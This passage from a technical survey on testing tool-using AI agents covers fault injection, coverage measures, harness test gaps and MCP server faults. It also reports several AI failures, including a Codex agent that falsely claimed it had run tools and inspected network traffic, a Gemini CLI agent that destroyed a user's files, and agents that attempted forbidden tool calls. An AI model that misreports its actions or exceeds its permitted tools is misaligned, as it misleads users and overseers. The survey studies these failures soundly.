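Chen and colleagues decide in advance what kind of recovery is possible. In the first scenario, the original tool still works and retrying can succeed. In the second, the fault injector blocks that tool for the entire run, and the agent has to use an equivalent one. In the third, it blocks every route, and the agent should stop and pass the task to a person. However, the existing benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping, even when it is correct, so the reported scores cover only the first two scenarios.

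Dip and colleagues show how much the mixture of faults can matter. They ran seven open models on ToolMaze's silent faults, with and without a harness that sends every call twice and keeps the second response.

| Task success (%) | Fault affects the first call | Fault affects the first two calls | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call sent once | 39.9 | 32.5 | 25.6 |
| Each call sent twice | 60.4 | 56.0 | 27.0 |

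Half of ToolMaze's silent faults affect only the first call. With this mix, sending every call twice raises average success by 11 points. If only one fault in ten disappeared after the first call, the gain calculated from the same figures would be about 3 points. Sending every call twice also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, which would make it unacceptable for `issue_refund` whatever its score.

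Scores also depend on the fault rate testers choose, so a score means little unless that rate is reported with it. Chen and colleagues make 40% of calls fail by default, which they describe as a deliberately severe test. At this setting, 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set did worse than without faults, by up to 46.7 points. Qwen3-4B, a small model, completed 64% of shop tasks without faults, 53% when 5% of calls failed, 49% when 10% failed, and 22% at the default setting.

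### A defect in ToolMaze's loop

A harness can also introduce an unplanned fault. Dip and colleagues found one while running ToolMaze. Models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply, and ToolMaze's loop ran only the first but stored the entire reply in the conversation. At the next step, the model's input included all the calls, so it could act as if they had all run. An agent that wrote an order lookup and a refund together might then tell the customer that the refund was on its way.

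The researchers changed the loop to store each reply only as far as its first call. They applied the change to every method they compared, then deleted and repeated the affected runs. They give no scores from before the change, so the size of the effect is unknown, both for their own runs and for Zhu and colleagues' earlier published results.

The defect could distort a ranking of models, because it affects only those that write several calls at once. It should matter less when a tester compares the same model with and without a fault, since the loop is the same both times. A tester can detect the defect by comparing the number of calls in the model's replies with the number the harness ran.

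### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Gaia2 and MCP-Atlas take opposite approaches to realism. One part of Gaia2 adds noise to the simulated phone. According to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, each tool call fails with a probability of 0.1 by default, and ten irrelevant events, such as new emails, occur per minute. Some tools' parameters also change. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored highest under these conditions, at 35.4%, and most of the other models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 20%.

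GPT-5 averaged 48.2% on the five main groups of tasks, so the noise probably lowered its score. But the noisy tasks come from a smaller selection, and their score combines the effects of failed calls, changed tools and distracting events. We can't tell from it how much of the loss came from failed calls.

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real servers. It injects no faults, so agents face whatever rate limits, page limits, version mismatches and temporary errors those servers produce. An automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failed runs from 20 models attributed 10.3% of them mainly to poor recovery from an error. That is between 3% and 4% of all runs, which is small compared with the losses in BENCH2ROBUST.

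Bandi and colleagues don't report how often the servers failed, so the low figure may reflect reliable servers as much as capable agents, and it doesn't show that injected faults exaggerate the problem. The diagnosis also assigns one main cause to each failed run. If a server returned only the first page of results and the agent took it for the complete list, the run could easily count as stopping too early, the most common cause at 18.7%. Live servers also change over time, so a later tester can't repeat the experiment exactly.

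A third approach is to probe real services directly. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but mistaken queries to 15 public research services, and 11 of them failed silently in at least one way. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 records when the correct number was 4,225. Six of the 14 services testable for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error, and three ignored a filter value with a typo.

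These faults resemble the permanent silent faults in ToolMaze more than the temporary ones. Repeating a call returned the same wrong count, and sending every call twice left 89.5% of agents' answers wrong, compared with 89.8% without the repeat. The faults were real, but agents triggered them because the researchers had changed one filter name in the documentation. With correct documentation, agents answered correctly 92.1% of the time. The results support injecting ignored filters and shortened pages, but the researchers found no comparable evidence for the study's other invented faults, such as a count that is always one too high.

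Even with a realistic fault, the test measures only how often an agent fails once the fault has occurred, and a shop also needs to know how often it occurs. In the catalogue tasks, 74.0% of faulty runs ended in a wrong answer. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of runs contained a fault, 24.6% of the agents' answers would be wrong, but the quarter is an assumption. A shop can count timeouts in its own logs. Silent faults leave no error message to count, so the shop would have to compare a sample of tool responses with its records.

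## Test suites and reported faults in released agent software

Many agents are open source, so researchers can examine their test suites and the fault reports that users file on GitHub, a site where developers share code. These sources can show whether developers deliberately cause faults when testing the software they release, and which faults users encounter. Experiments show only what agents do when a tester causes a fault.

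### What developers test

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

| Kind of test in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests of functions and components | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
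| Evaluations, benchmarks or hostile scenarios | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with planted instructions or other hostile prompts | 8 | 5.1% |

Some of these tests cover edge cases. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has a test for whether login text inside a web address can bypass the list of permitted sites. Another project checks that its harness rejects file paths containing line breaks or null bytes. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has evaluations that check whether the model chooses the expected sequence of tools.

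Dai and colleagues conclude that tests of boundary violations and multi-step tool use are much less systematic than conventional tests. They use "boundary" to mean a limit on what the agent may do, such as which folders it can change. They didn't count tests of boundary values, such as trying both 500.00 and 500.01 when the limit is 500, so the review can't show how many projects include them.

The review also records only whether a kind of test exists, so a project with one parser test and a project with a thousand both count as having conventional tests. Measuring how much of the software the tests cover requires running them.

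### Harness code that depends on the model

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, did this for ten widely used agent systems, each with at least 10,000 stars. They paid special attention to *LLM-dependent harness code*, which uses a value derived from the model's output or runs only when such a value meets some condition. On average, this code makes up 22% of a system's lines but 32% of its branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at a decision.

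These four lines, simplified from an example in the paper, run the tool calls in a model's reply:

```python
for call in message.tool_calls or []:
    tool = TOOLS[call.function.name]
    args = json.loads(call.function.arguments)
    results.append(tool(**args))
```

The third line turns the argument string into values the tool can use. Suppose the model writes this string for `issue_refund` and leaves out the closing brace:

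`{"order_id": "88213", "amount": 40.00, "currency": "USD", "reason": "damaged"`

The string isn't valid JSON, so `json.loads` raises an error. These lines don't handle the error, so the loop stops and the model never receives a message that would help it correct the call.

The result is worse if the reply contains two refund calls and only the second is malformed. The first refund has already gone through, but the harness stops before reporting that to the model. If the application then restarts the turn, the agent may pay the first customer again. A test with one well-formed call would not catch this problem, even though it runs all four lines.

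### How much of this code the tests exercise

The study uses three measures. *Line coverage* is the share of lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of branches they take, so a yes-or-no decision needs at least one test for each answer. *Mutation score* is the share of small faults, planted in the code by a program, that make a test fail. A planted fault might change "at most 500" to "less than 500".

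| LLM-dependent harness code (%) | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83 | 83.09 | 70.94 |
| Roo Code | 68.14 | 62.18 | 60.86 |
| OpenClaw | 56.73 | 50.55 | 53.18 |
| OpenHands | 54.91 | 53.42 | 41.66 |
| Aider | 53.87 | 48.93 | 35.10 |
| SWE-agent | 44.81 | 44.15 | 24.11 |
| Browser Use | 28.30 | 25.48 | 25.23 |
| PR-Agent | 27.09 | 25.76 | 16.91 |
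| GPT Researcher | 10.67 | 11.49 | 4.47 |
| RD-Agent | 5.39 | 6.73 | 3.58 |
| Average | 44.27 | 41.18 | 33.60 |

The systems vary widely around the averages. Five have tests for more than half of these lines, while GPT Researcher and RD-Agent have tests for very few.

Across whole projects, average line coverage is 49.48%, slightly higher than for the code that interprets the model's output, but average branch coverage is lower, at 36.84%. Tests are thin throughout these systems, and developers don't clearly neglect the output-interpreting code more than the rest.

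A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault. On average, 38.36% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran, and another 25.92% were in code that the tests ran without any of them failing. The tests therefore detected only a little more than half of the planted faults they reached.

Roo Code is about the same size as Kimi Code and has nearly as many tests, but its line coverage is almost 25 points lower. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's lead to reusable testing tools, including fake models that return scripted replies and local servers that imitate outside services. With these, a developer can create a realistic tool call or failed response in a few lines of code. OpenClaw's tests also use many substitutes for models and tools, but developers have to assemble them separately for each case. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a close reading of only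 a few systems.

### Which decisions the tests miss

The researchers also classified 700 randomly chosen decisions in this code. The tests covered every outcome for 25.57% of them, some outcomes for 24.57% and none for 49.86%. The table shows selected groups, which overlap because the researchers classified each decision both by its purpose and by the kind of check it makes.

| Kind of decision | Decisions sampled | Every outcome tested |
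|---|---|---|
| Whether a policy allows an action | 30 | 50.0% |
| How to handle a tool call | 165 | 38.2% |
| Whether a value matches a word or pattern | 233 | 30.5% |
| Whether a value is present and has the right structure | 330 | 22.1% |
| Whether a size or number passes a threshold | 107 | 18.7% |
| How to handle tool responses and other feedback | 87 | 18.4% |
| How to recover from an error | 51 | 17.6% |
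| How to coordinate the agent's steps | 98 | 14.3% |

Tool calls are easier to test than error recovery because a schema defines their arguments, so a developer can see which values to try. To test recovery, a developer may have to recreate an earlier conversation, a failed call and the state the failure left behind. The suites have few tests of recovery and the handling of tool responses, though tests would be most useful there because agents often went wrong at both in the fault-injection experiments.

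Thresholds are a surprising weakness, since boundary values are easy to choose once the limit is known. The paper suggests that the hard part is getting a chosen value to the check, because other code may parse or transform the model's output first.

A test suite can reach full branch coverage without testing the boundary. Refunds of 100 and 600 dollars cover both outcomes of the shop's 500-dollar check, but they wouldn't show whether the code confuses "at most" with "less than". The mutation score can expose this gap, because both tests would still pass if one comparison were swapped for the other.

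### HarnessTester

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which finds untested LLM-dependent code and has a language model write tests for it. The main difficulty is creating situations that could really occur. If a test gives the harness a tool call without a field that earlier code always supplies, the resulting crash is weak evidence of a fault in the released software. HarnessTester gives the model rules for keeping data formats and the order of events realistic, and lets it look up definitions in the agent's code.

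With GPT-5-mini and two hours per system, HarnessTester raised line coverage of this code by an average of 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41 points.

To see whether the tests also find faults, the researchers collected 250 faults that developers had already fixed and that the test suites of the time had missed. They told each test generator which function or class contained the fault, but not what was wrong. A generated test counted only if it failed on the faulty version, passed on the repaired one and exposed the fault the developers had fixed.

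| Generator | Faults found | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 |
| HarnessTester without the rules and code lookup | 15 | 5 | $64.92 |
| Best existing generator for each language | 2 | 0 | $21.68 |

The existing generators were built for ordinary software, which partly explains the gap between 43 and 2. The middle row better shows what the new parts contribute, and it suggests that realistic setups account for most of the gain. HarnessTester still missed 207 of the 250 faults, even though it had information about where to look.

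The researchers also ran HarnessTester on recent versions of the systems, choosing 100 functions from each codebase. It found 122 faults, of which 88 were previously unknown. Eleven of those 88 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77. The paper doesn't give the number of false alarms in this part of the study, so we can't tell how much checking the 122 faults required.

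One of the new faults was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of the agent's actions. The code handled text, dictionaries and simple lists, but not a list inside another list, so if the model wrote a tool call with a table of values, a secret in the table was saved unchanged. A test with a secret in an ordinary text field would have passed.

### The same bad argument in different harnesses

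In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied faults that appear only when the model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly. They found 255 such faults in reports about two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two libraries for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI.

In 108 of the reports, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result. The agent or its session crashed in 71 reports. The agent showed an error message instead of its normal output in 34, repeated a failing action in 33 and stopped responding in nine.

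Unexpected tool arguments triggered 62 of the faults. What the user saw depended heavily on the harness.

| Reports of unexpected arguments | Crash | Repeated action | Error shown to the user | Wrong result or hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 7 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 29 |
| Codex | 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| LangChain | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

In LangChain, a tool-call error often ends the program. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model, which tries again and may repeat the mistake. CrewAI often shows the error to the user. In one reported CrewAI fault, the model left out a required argument called `coworker`. The harness substituted an empty value and ran the tool anyway, and the user received a message about a "NoneType" object. A check for required arguments would have caught the omission before the tool ran.

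Some valid arguments also cause faults. In one Gemini CLI fault report, the model put backticks in its description of a code change. The harness passed the description to the command shell, which treats anything between backticks as a command, and part of the description disappeared. Testers should therefore include backticks and quotation marks among their extreme values for any text that a tool passes to a shell.

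Developers had merged a change to the harness in 22 of the 62 cases involving arguments, but in only one of the 20 cases where the agent made a false statement about its work or surroundings. In one false-statement case, Codex claimed that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, but the harness had no record of those calls. An argument check is easy to add to a harness, whereas detecting a false claim requires comparing what the agent said with its tool calls.

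### Faults in MCP servers

The reports above concern agents, but the tools they call have faults too. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 407 fault reports about the MCP functions of open-source servers. They assigned these reports 419 labels, because one report can describe more than one fault.

| Where the fault arose | Labels | Share |
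|---|---|---|
| How the server defines and runs its tools | 133 | 32% |
| How the host application launches and connects to the server | 120 | 29% |
| The server's own setup and environment | 115 | 27% |
| Documentation | 29 | 7% |
| General programming | 22 | 5% |

Faults in schemas and argument parsing make up 5% of the labels. Fourteen labels describe a mismatch between a tool's declared schema and the input it receives, such as a wrong type, a missing required field or a misread optional one. Seven more describe outdated tool interfaces or code that parses arguments inconsistently. Missing or incompatible software packages on the server account for 49 labels, more than twice as many as those two groups combined.

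A schema fault can make a correct call fail. If the schema for `issue_refund` asks for a number but the tool's code expects text, a model that follows the schema will get an error. A tester who assumes the schema is right will blame the model. Only four labels describe a model writing a wrong or outdated call. The reports come from the servers' own repositories, where users are more likely to report problems with the server, so the small number of labels doesn't show that models are rarely at fault.

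Another 18 labels concern how servers handle tool responses, mostly ones that were too large or had the wrong structure. In five cases, the tool logged a success but the action didn't have its intended effect. The same silent failure misled agents in the experiments.

Taraghi and colleagues recommend testing servers with empty, partial, malformed and oversized responses. They also advise developers to start the server the same way the host application does when testing. A server that works when a developer starts it by hand can fail if the host uses a different folder, launch command or environment setting.

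### Missing checks in shared MCP software

Many MCP servers rely on official software toolkits to check incoming messages, so one missing check can affect many servers. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine whether the Python and TypeScript toolkits enforce the rules in the protocol's specification. Their program, also called MCPGuard, compares the protocol's schema with the toolkits' data definitions and uses a language model to look for other missing checks. It then tests the suspected gaps by sending values that break the rules to the toolkits.

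The study confirmed 13 gaps in the Python toolkit and 19 in the TypeScript one. In one boundary fault, the Python toolkit accepted a `costPriority` setting of 1001, although the specification requires a value between 0 and 1. Two existing test suites found none of the 32 gaps, because they mostly send valid messages and check that the server responds correctly. Only five of the 39 gaps that the language model suspected were real when checked.

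The researchers then tested 32 public servers written in TypeScript. They sent each one a malformed website address and a malformed icon address during the opening handshake, in which client and server exchange versions and descriptions of themselves. All 32 accepted both.

A single missing check in a shared toolkit could explain all 32 cases, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence about server developers than 32 independent failures would be. Accepting a malformed address may also be harmless if the server never displays or opens it. Some servers have additional checks where the value matters more. Of the 21 that supported requests for data, 15 rejected a malformed identifier in the request, five searched for it and found nothing, and one accepted it.

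### Files lost after a failed command

In July 2025, a Gemini CLI user lost files because the agent misread the result of a failed command, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. According to a report the database collected, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one, but the agent's command to create the new folder failed.

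The agent then tried to move the files to a folder that didn't exist. Slashdot, which quotes Gupta's post, explains that each move instead renamed the file to the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that the command had "likely failed silently". This is a guess, and it doesn't establish whether the agent ignored an error or never received one. If the agent ignored an error, the developers should improve how it responds to error messages. If it never received one, the harness should check that the folder exists before moving anything, which would have saved the files in either case.

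### Why fault reports give no failure rate

Fault reports can show how a failure happened, especially when they include the tool calls and the code that handled them, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many runs succeeded. Ten reports of duplicate refunds would be one per 100 refunds if agents had issued 1,000, but one per million if they had issued ten million.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how many failures occur. Users can report only the problems they notice, so crashes are more likely to be reported than wrong answers that look right. Silent errors were still the largest group in the study by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that they are a serious problem, and their true share could be larger.

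Chen's team filtered 32,373 reports down to 3,037 that described relevant faults and had enough discussion to analyse. The 255 faults they studied are 8.4% of those 3,037 reports, not of agent runs. The team also set different discussion requirements for each project, so the totals can't show whether Codex or CrewAI is more reliable.

Taraghi and colleagues used only closed reports and removed 309 that were stale, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The remaining reports are easier to classify, but this filtering may have excluded faults that depend on rare model outputs, because those are hard to reproduce.

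Their survey of 41 MCP practitioners shows that report counts can differ greatly from experience. Problems with tool responses account for only 4% of the labels, but two-thirds of those who answered the question about these problems had encountered them. The survey doesn't provide a failure rate either, because they asked whether people had ever encountered a problem, not how often. People who had encountered many problems may also have been more willing to answer.

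Developers can still turn a fault report into a useful test. Chen and colleagues suggest saving or imitating the model output that triggered the fault. For the refund agent, a developer could save the argument string with the missing brace and pass it to the harness after every code change. The test needs no language model, so the developer can check the repair without waiting for a model to repeat the mistake.

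## Measures of coverage for agent tests

Adding a test for each reported fault improves a test suite, but it doesn't show how much the suite still misses. Testers estimate this with *coverage*, the share of a defined set of things to test that the suite has exercised:

coverage = items exercised ÷ items in the set

Choosing the set is the hard part, because the refund agent has 16,800 combinations of arguments and tool responses, and customers can phrase a request in any number of ways. Testers therefore use a smaller set, such as tools, pairs of values or lines of code, and the score doesn't measure anything outside it.

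The coverage score also depends on what a test must do to count. In the agent systems that Xiong and colleagues studied, tests exercised at least one outcome of 61% of the sampled tool-call decisions, but every outcome of only 38%. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) applies a similar distinction to single runs. At its loosest level, a requirement counts as covered if a suitable tool call returned a usable response. At the next level, the call's arguments must also meet the task's constraints. An agent that looks up the wrong order and gets a normal response would earn credit only at the loosest level.

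### Five measures from AgentAssay

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines five coverage measures for agents, each with a score from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | tools the agent called | the arguments |
| Path | distinct sequences of actions and tool calls | the values in each call |
| State | distinct states of the conversation and its data | which states matter most |
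| Boundary | parameters tried at an extreme | combinations of extremes |
| Model | language models tested, out of those the agent should support | changes to the harness |

The formulas for tools and boundaries are simple fractions:

tool coverage = tools called in at least one run ÷ tools available to the agent

boundary coverage = parameters tried at or near an extreme ÷ parameters with defined extremes

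A parameter counts as covered once a call uses a value near its minimum or maximum. For `issue_refund`, the tester also has to decide which values in a fixed list are its extremes. Suppose they choose the first and last permitted values, treat true and false as the extremes of `notify`, and write four requests, all for the same ordinary order, that lead to these calls.

| Call | `amount` | `currency` | `reason` | `notify` |
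|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.00 | EUR | not_delivered | absent |
| 2 | 40.00 | GBP | not_delivered | absent |
| 3 | 40.00 | EUR | other | absent |
| 4 | 40.00 | EUR | not_delivered | false |

Each call puts a different parameter at an extreme, so boundary coverage is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. But the suite includes only one of the six boundary values for `amount`, and no call combines two extremes, which even pairwise testing would require. Every conversation also begins with a complete request about an order that the shop hasn't refunded. The score would still be 0.8 if the refund service had paid the wrong amount every time, because the formula doesn't involve an oracle.

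Boundary coverage also does not count some correct behaviour. If a customer asks for 500.01 and the agent rightly declines to call the tool, the run adds nothing to the score because no extreme value reaches the tool.

State coverage can expose the suite's narrow range of conversations, but it has no natural total. Bhardwaj uses this formula, where *n* is the number of distinct states reached and λ is the number a tester expects for that kind of agent:

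state coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ)

If the four calls reach one state, the suite scores 0.05 when λ is 20 and 0.18 when λ is 5. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testers need test results to set λ, so scores from teams with different values aren't comparable.

AgentAssay combines the five scores by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, which penalises a single weak area more than an ordinary average would. If state coverage is 0.05 and the other four scores are 0.8, the overall score is 0.46. The low score shows that there is a gap in coverage, but the tester needs the separate scores to locate it.

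### Links between agents and tools

A large shop might use several agents: one to receive every message, one to answer questions and one to issue refunds. In such a workflow, developers specify which tools each agent may use and which agents can hand over a conversation to which others. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, count four kinds of item:

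- agents that a conversation can reach
- permitted links between an agent and a tool
- forbidden links between an agent and a tool
- delegation links, along which one agent hands over to another

One example is an airline's customer-service workflow with three agents and two tools. It has 13 items to cover: the three agents, two permitted links, four forbidden links and four delegation links. A forbidden link counts as covered only if there is positive evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked call. The absence of a call isn't enough, because the agent may never have had a reason to make one.

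The researchers tested ten workflows with 49 agents and 354 links. For each link, a language model wrote a request meant to make an agent use it, without naming the tool or the agent. If the expected call or handover didn't happen, the model could revise the request, for up to five attempts.

| Kind of link | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool | 65 | agents used 45 (69%) |
| Delegation | 41 | agents used 31 (76%) |
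| Forbidden tool | 248 | agents tried to use 23 (9%) |

A covered link can still be faulty. In one workflow, the first agent should hand users who prefer Spanish over to a Spanish-speaking agent. In the first three attempts, it answered the user itself. The fourth request asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the agent handed the user over. The link then counted as covered, although the three failures suggest that many Spanish speakers would never reach the right agent.

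An uncovered link may be an error in the list of permitted links rather than a sign of a missing test. Of the 20 permitted links that no test covered, 11 were in one investment workflow, where many of the listed links weren't tools that the harness could call. In that case, the developer should correct the list before writing more tests.

For forbidden links, the result counts failures, so a lower number is better. Six of the ten workflows had at least one failure. The evaluation counted only attempted calls, so for the other 225 links, it doesn't show whether the agent resisted a tempting request or the request wasn't tempting.

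These results come from one run of each evaluation, using an older model (GPT-4.1 mini) and stand-in tools. The checks don't assess whether an answer is true. When a tool returned malformed data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply, and the run passed because the agent had called the right tool without crashing.

### Sequences of tool calls

Code coverage can show whether tests exercise the harness, but it says little about the model's choices. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, point out that a coding agent can run the same harness code when it reads a file and when it overwrites one. They count distinct sequences of tool calls instead. If the refund agent also had a tool called `look_up_order`, tests might produce these sequences:

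| Sequence | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| `look_up_order` → `issue_refund` | an ordinary refund |
| `issue_refund` | a refund without checking the order |
| `look_up_order` → `issue_refund` → `issue_refund` | a duplicate refund |

Different sequences of tool calls could run the same lines of the harness. A test generator can keep any request that produces a new sequence and vary it further. In security tests, Zhang and colleagues found clearly fewer vulnerabilities when they stopped using new sequences as a signal, which is evidence that this signal can help a search find faults.

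Sequences of tool calls leave out the arguments, so a correct refund of 40 dollars and a mistaken refund of 400 look identical. They can also make a test suite look more varied than it is, because one unnecessary lookup creates a new sequence.

To turn the count into a percentage, a tester needs to know how many sequences are possible. Bhardwaj suggests Chao1, an estimator that ecologists use to work out how many species they haven't yet seen. For *d* distinct sequences, of which *f₁* appeared once and *f₂* appeared twice, it gives:

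estimated total = d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose tests of the refund agent produce ten distinct sequences, four seen once and two seen twice. The estimated total is 10 + 16 ÷ 4 = 14, so path coverage is 71%. If the next run produces a new sequence, the estimate rises to 11 + 25 ÷ 4 = 17.25 and coverage falls to 64%. The drop is reasonable because a new sequence suggests that more remain, but a team that rewards higher coverage would be penalising a useful test.

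The estimate also depends on which requests the tester sends. If no test customer mentions two orders, the estimate can't account for the sequences such customers would cause. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists coverage criteria for an agent's sequence of steps as an open problem, along with deciding which sequences are acceptable.

### Auditing an existing benchmark

Another approach is to generate new test cases and count how many an existing benchmark does not cover. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) does this for three safety benchmarks. It summarises the lessons of each benchmark as short safety rules, gives the rules to an agent and counts the new cases in which the agent still acts unsafely. Most of these cases involve ordinary users, not attackers. For example, a search may return several matches and the agent may pick one without asking.

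The table shows the average percentage of unanticipated cases across four environments per benchmark, with 500 new cases in each environment.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60 | 59 | 20 |
| AgentHarm | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| ToolSafety | 60 | 22 | 22 |

The benchmarks clearly miss some unsafe situations, but these percentages also depend on the agent and on how the new cases are generated. For ToolSafety, the result ranges from 22% to 60% across agents. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the stronger GPT-5 acted unsafely in only 7% to 13% of new cases, probably because it applied the rules to situations the rules didn't mention. For GPT-4o mini with email tools, the figure was 56% with the researchers' own method and 32% when a model simply wrote unsafe scenarios from a description of the agent.

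Chen and colleagues also varied the number of new cases from 10 to 100 in two environments. The percentage of failures rose at first and then levelled off. They interpret this as gradual progress towards broader coverage, but a level percentage doesn't mean that the generator is running out of failures. At a steady 50%, 100 cases contain 50 failures and 200 contain 100. To show that the search is nearing its end, they would have to count the distinct failures that each new batch adds.

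### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A test can't reveal a fault in something it never exercises, but the link between coverage and finding faults is weaker than this suggests, even in ordinary software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which coverage had no strong correlation with a suite's effectiveness once they accounted for the number of tests. Larger suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, which can make coverage look more important than it is.

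There is even less evidence that higher coverage goes with finding more faults in agents. Bhardwaj states that it does, but AgentAssay's published experiments don't compare coverage with the number of faults found. In the AgentEval experiments, the method that covered the fewest workflow boundaries found almost as many confirmed faults as the one that covered the most.

The most direct evidence comes from planted faults. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in the ten workflows from their coverage study. They removed delegation links, lifted restrictions, made tools return errors and deleted agents' instructions. They then compared four test suites over 29,601 agent runs. The table shows the percentage of detectable faults each suite caught.

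| Suite | Faults that changed tool use or delegation | Faults that led to a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Agents within two handovers of the start, and their tools | 72 | 56 |
| One test per agent, plus one for a tool if it has any | 56 | 50 |
| A random tenth of all items | 49 | 40 |
| Every agent and link | 100 | 100 |

The full suite scores 100% by definition, because the researchers counted a fault as detectable only if at least one relevant test from that suite caught it. The suites also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing tests by coverage is better than running more of them. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tests. A random tenth of the items caught almost half of the faults, although some of those detections may be due to chance, because running each test three times and taking the majority result reduces variation between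 runs but doesn't remove it.

The three smaller suites caught only 19% to 28% of removed restrictions, counting any change in the agent's steps or in whether it completed the task as a catch. An agent rarely tries a forbidden tool unless a request leads it to, so tests of ordinary tasks usually pass even when the restriction is missing. The smaller suites also missed most cases where an agent had lost its instructions. A tester who suspects a particular kind of fault should therefore count the items where it could occur, such as forbidden links.

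A test can also trigger a fault without detecting it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, 2026) examined more than 6,000 faulty programs written by language models. Automatically generated tests often detected almost none of the faults, because their oracles didn't flag the wrong behaviour even when the tests triggered it. Mutation testing, which measures a suite by the planted faults it catches, did only slightly better than code coverage. The study concerns programs rather than agents, but a weak oracle can miss an agent's faults in the same way.

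### The debate over neuron coverage

Researchers had a similar debate about neural networks before tool-using agents were common. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Supporters compare an inactive neuron to a line of code that no test has run. Critics reply that a tester can read a line of code to learn its purpose, but an active neuron doesn't show that the network has handled any particular situation.

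Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, extended the idea to language models with nine measures based on neurons, attention and uncertainty. They report that tests guided by these measures exposed false or toxic answers more often than the baseline methods did.

Such a score can also approach its maximum easily. In their test of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,000 questions generated from a single category activated 91% of neurons at least once. Questions generated from all categories activated 99.6%, so this measure barely distinguishes a narrow suite from a broad one. A stricter measure, which counts only neurons that were among the most active in their layer, rose from 19% with a single category to 32% with all of them. Both measures require access to the model's internal activity, which a team that uses a model through an online service usually doesn't have.

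### Coverage as a guide and as a target

Coverage is most useful for choosing the next test. A list of forbidden links would have shown the testers of the smaller suites which requests to add, and a generator can use new tool sequences to select which requests to vary. Both uses work even if the total coverage score does not predict how many faults remain.

A required score gives developers a reason to write shallow tests. AgentAssay's release rule allows automatic release only if the tests pass and overall coverage reaches a chosen minimum. A team with a boundary coverage of 0.8 could raise it to 1.0 by adding one test with a very long order number. A test in which the refund service pays the customer and then times out would take more work and might not raise the score, but it could prevent a duplicate payment. However, the rule sends low-coverage releases to a person instead of blocking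 them, which reduces the pressure to inflate the score.

A coverage minimum is still reasonable for a short list of items that the shop must test, such as every link that could let the wrong agent issue a refund. The team can also plant a few faults, such as a missing confirmation step, to see whether the suite catches them.

### What a coverage report should state

A coverage percentage is meaningful only if readers know what the tester counted and how. A useful report on the refund agent might include the following.

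| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Set counted | seven requested amounts, from −40.00 to 500.01; all seven tried, ten runs each |
| States reached | orders with no earlier refund, and orders refunded in full |
| Oracle | a program compares the payment records with the shop's rules; a person reads the agent's messages |
| Omissions | partial refunds, late payments after a timeout, requests about two orders, languages other than English |

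The report should list requested amounts separately from the amounts in the agent's tool calls, because a correct refusal at 500.01 produces no call. It should also show how many of the ten runs passed for each amount, since one success and ten successes give the same coverage.

The tester should also record the schema version, because a schema change can change the score even when the tests stay the same. If the developer adds a sixth parameter to `issue_refund`, the four-call suite's boundary coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If the developer instead removes `order_id` and has the harness supply it, coverage rises to 1.0.

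## What a limited number of runs can show

A refund agent that handles a request for 500.01 correctly ten times in a row may still get it wrong for one customer in twenty. If it fails this case in 5% of runs, ten independent runs all pass with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a failure rate *p* and *n* runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

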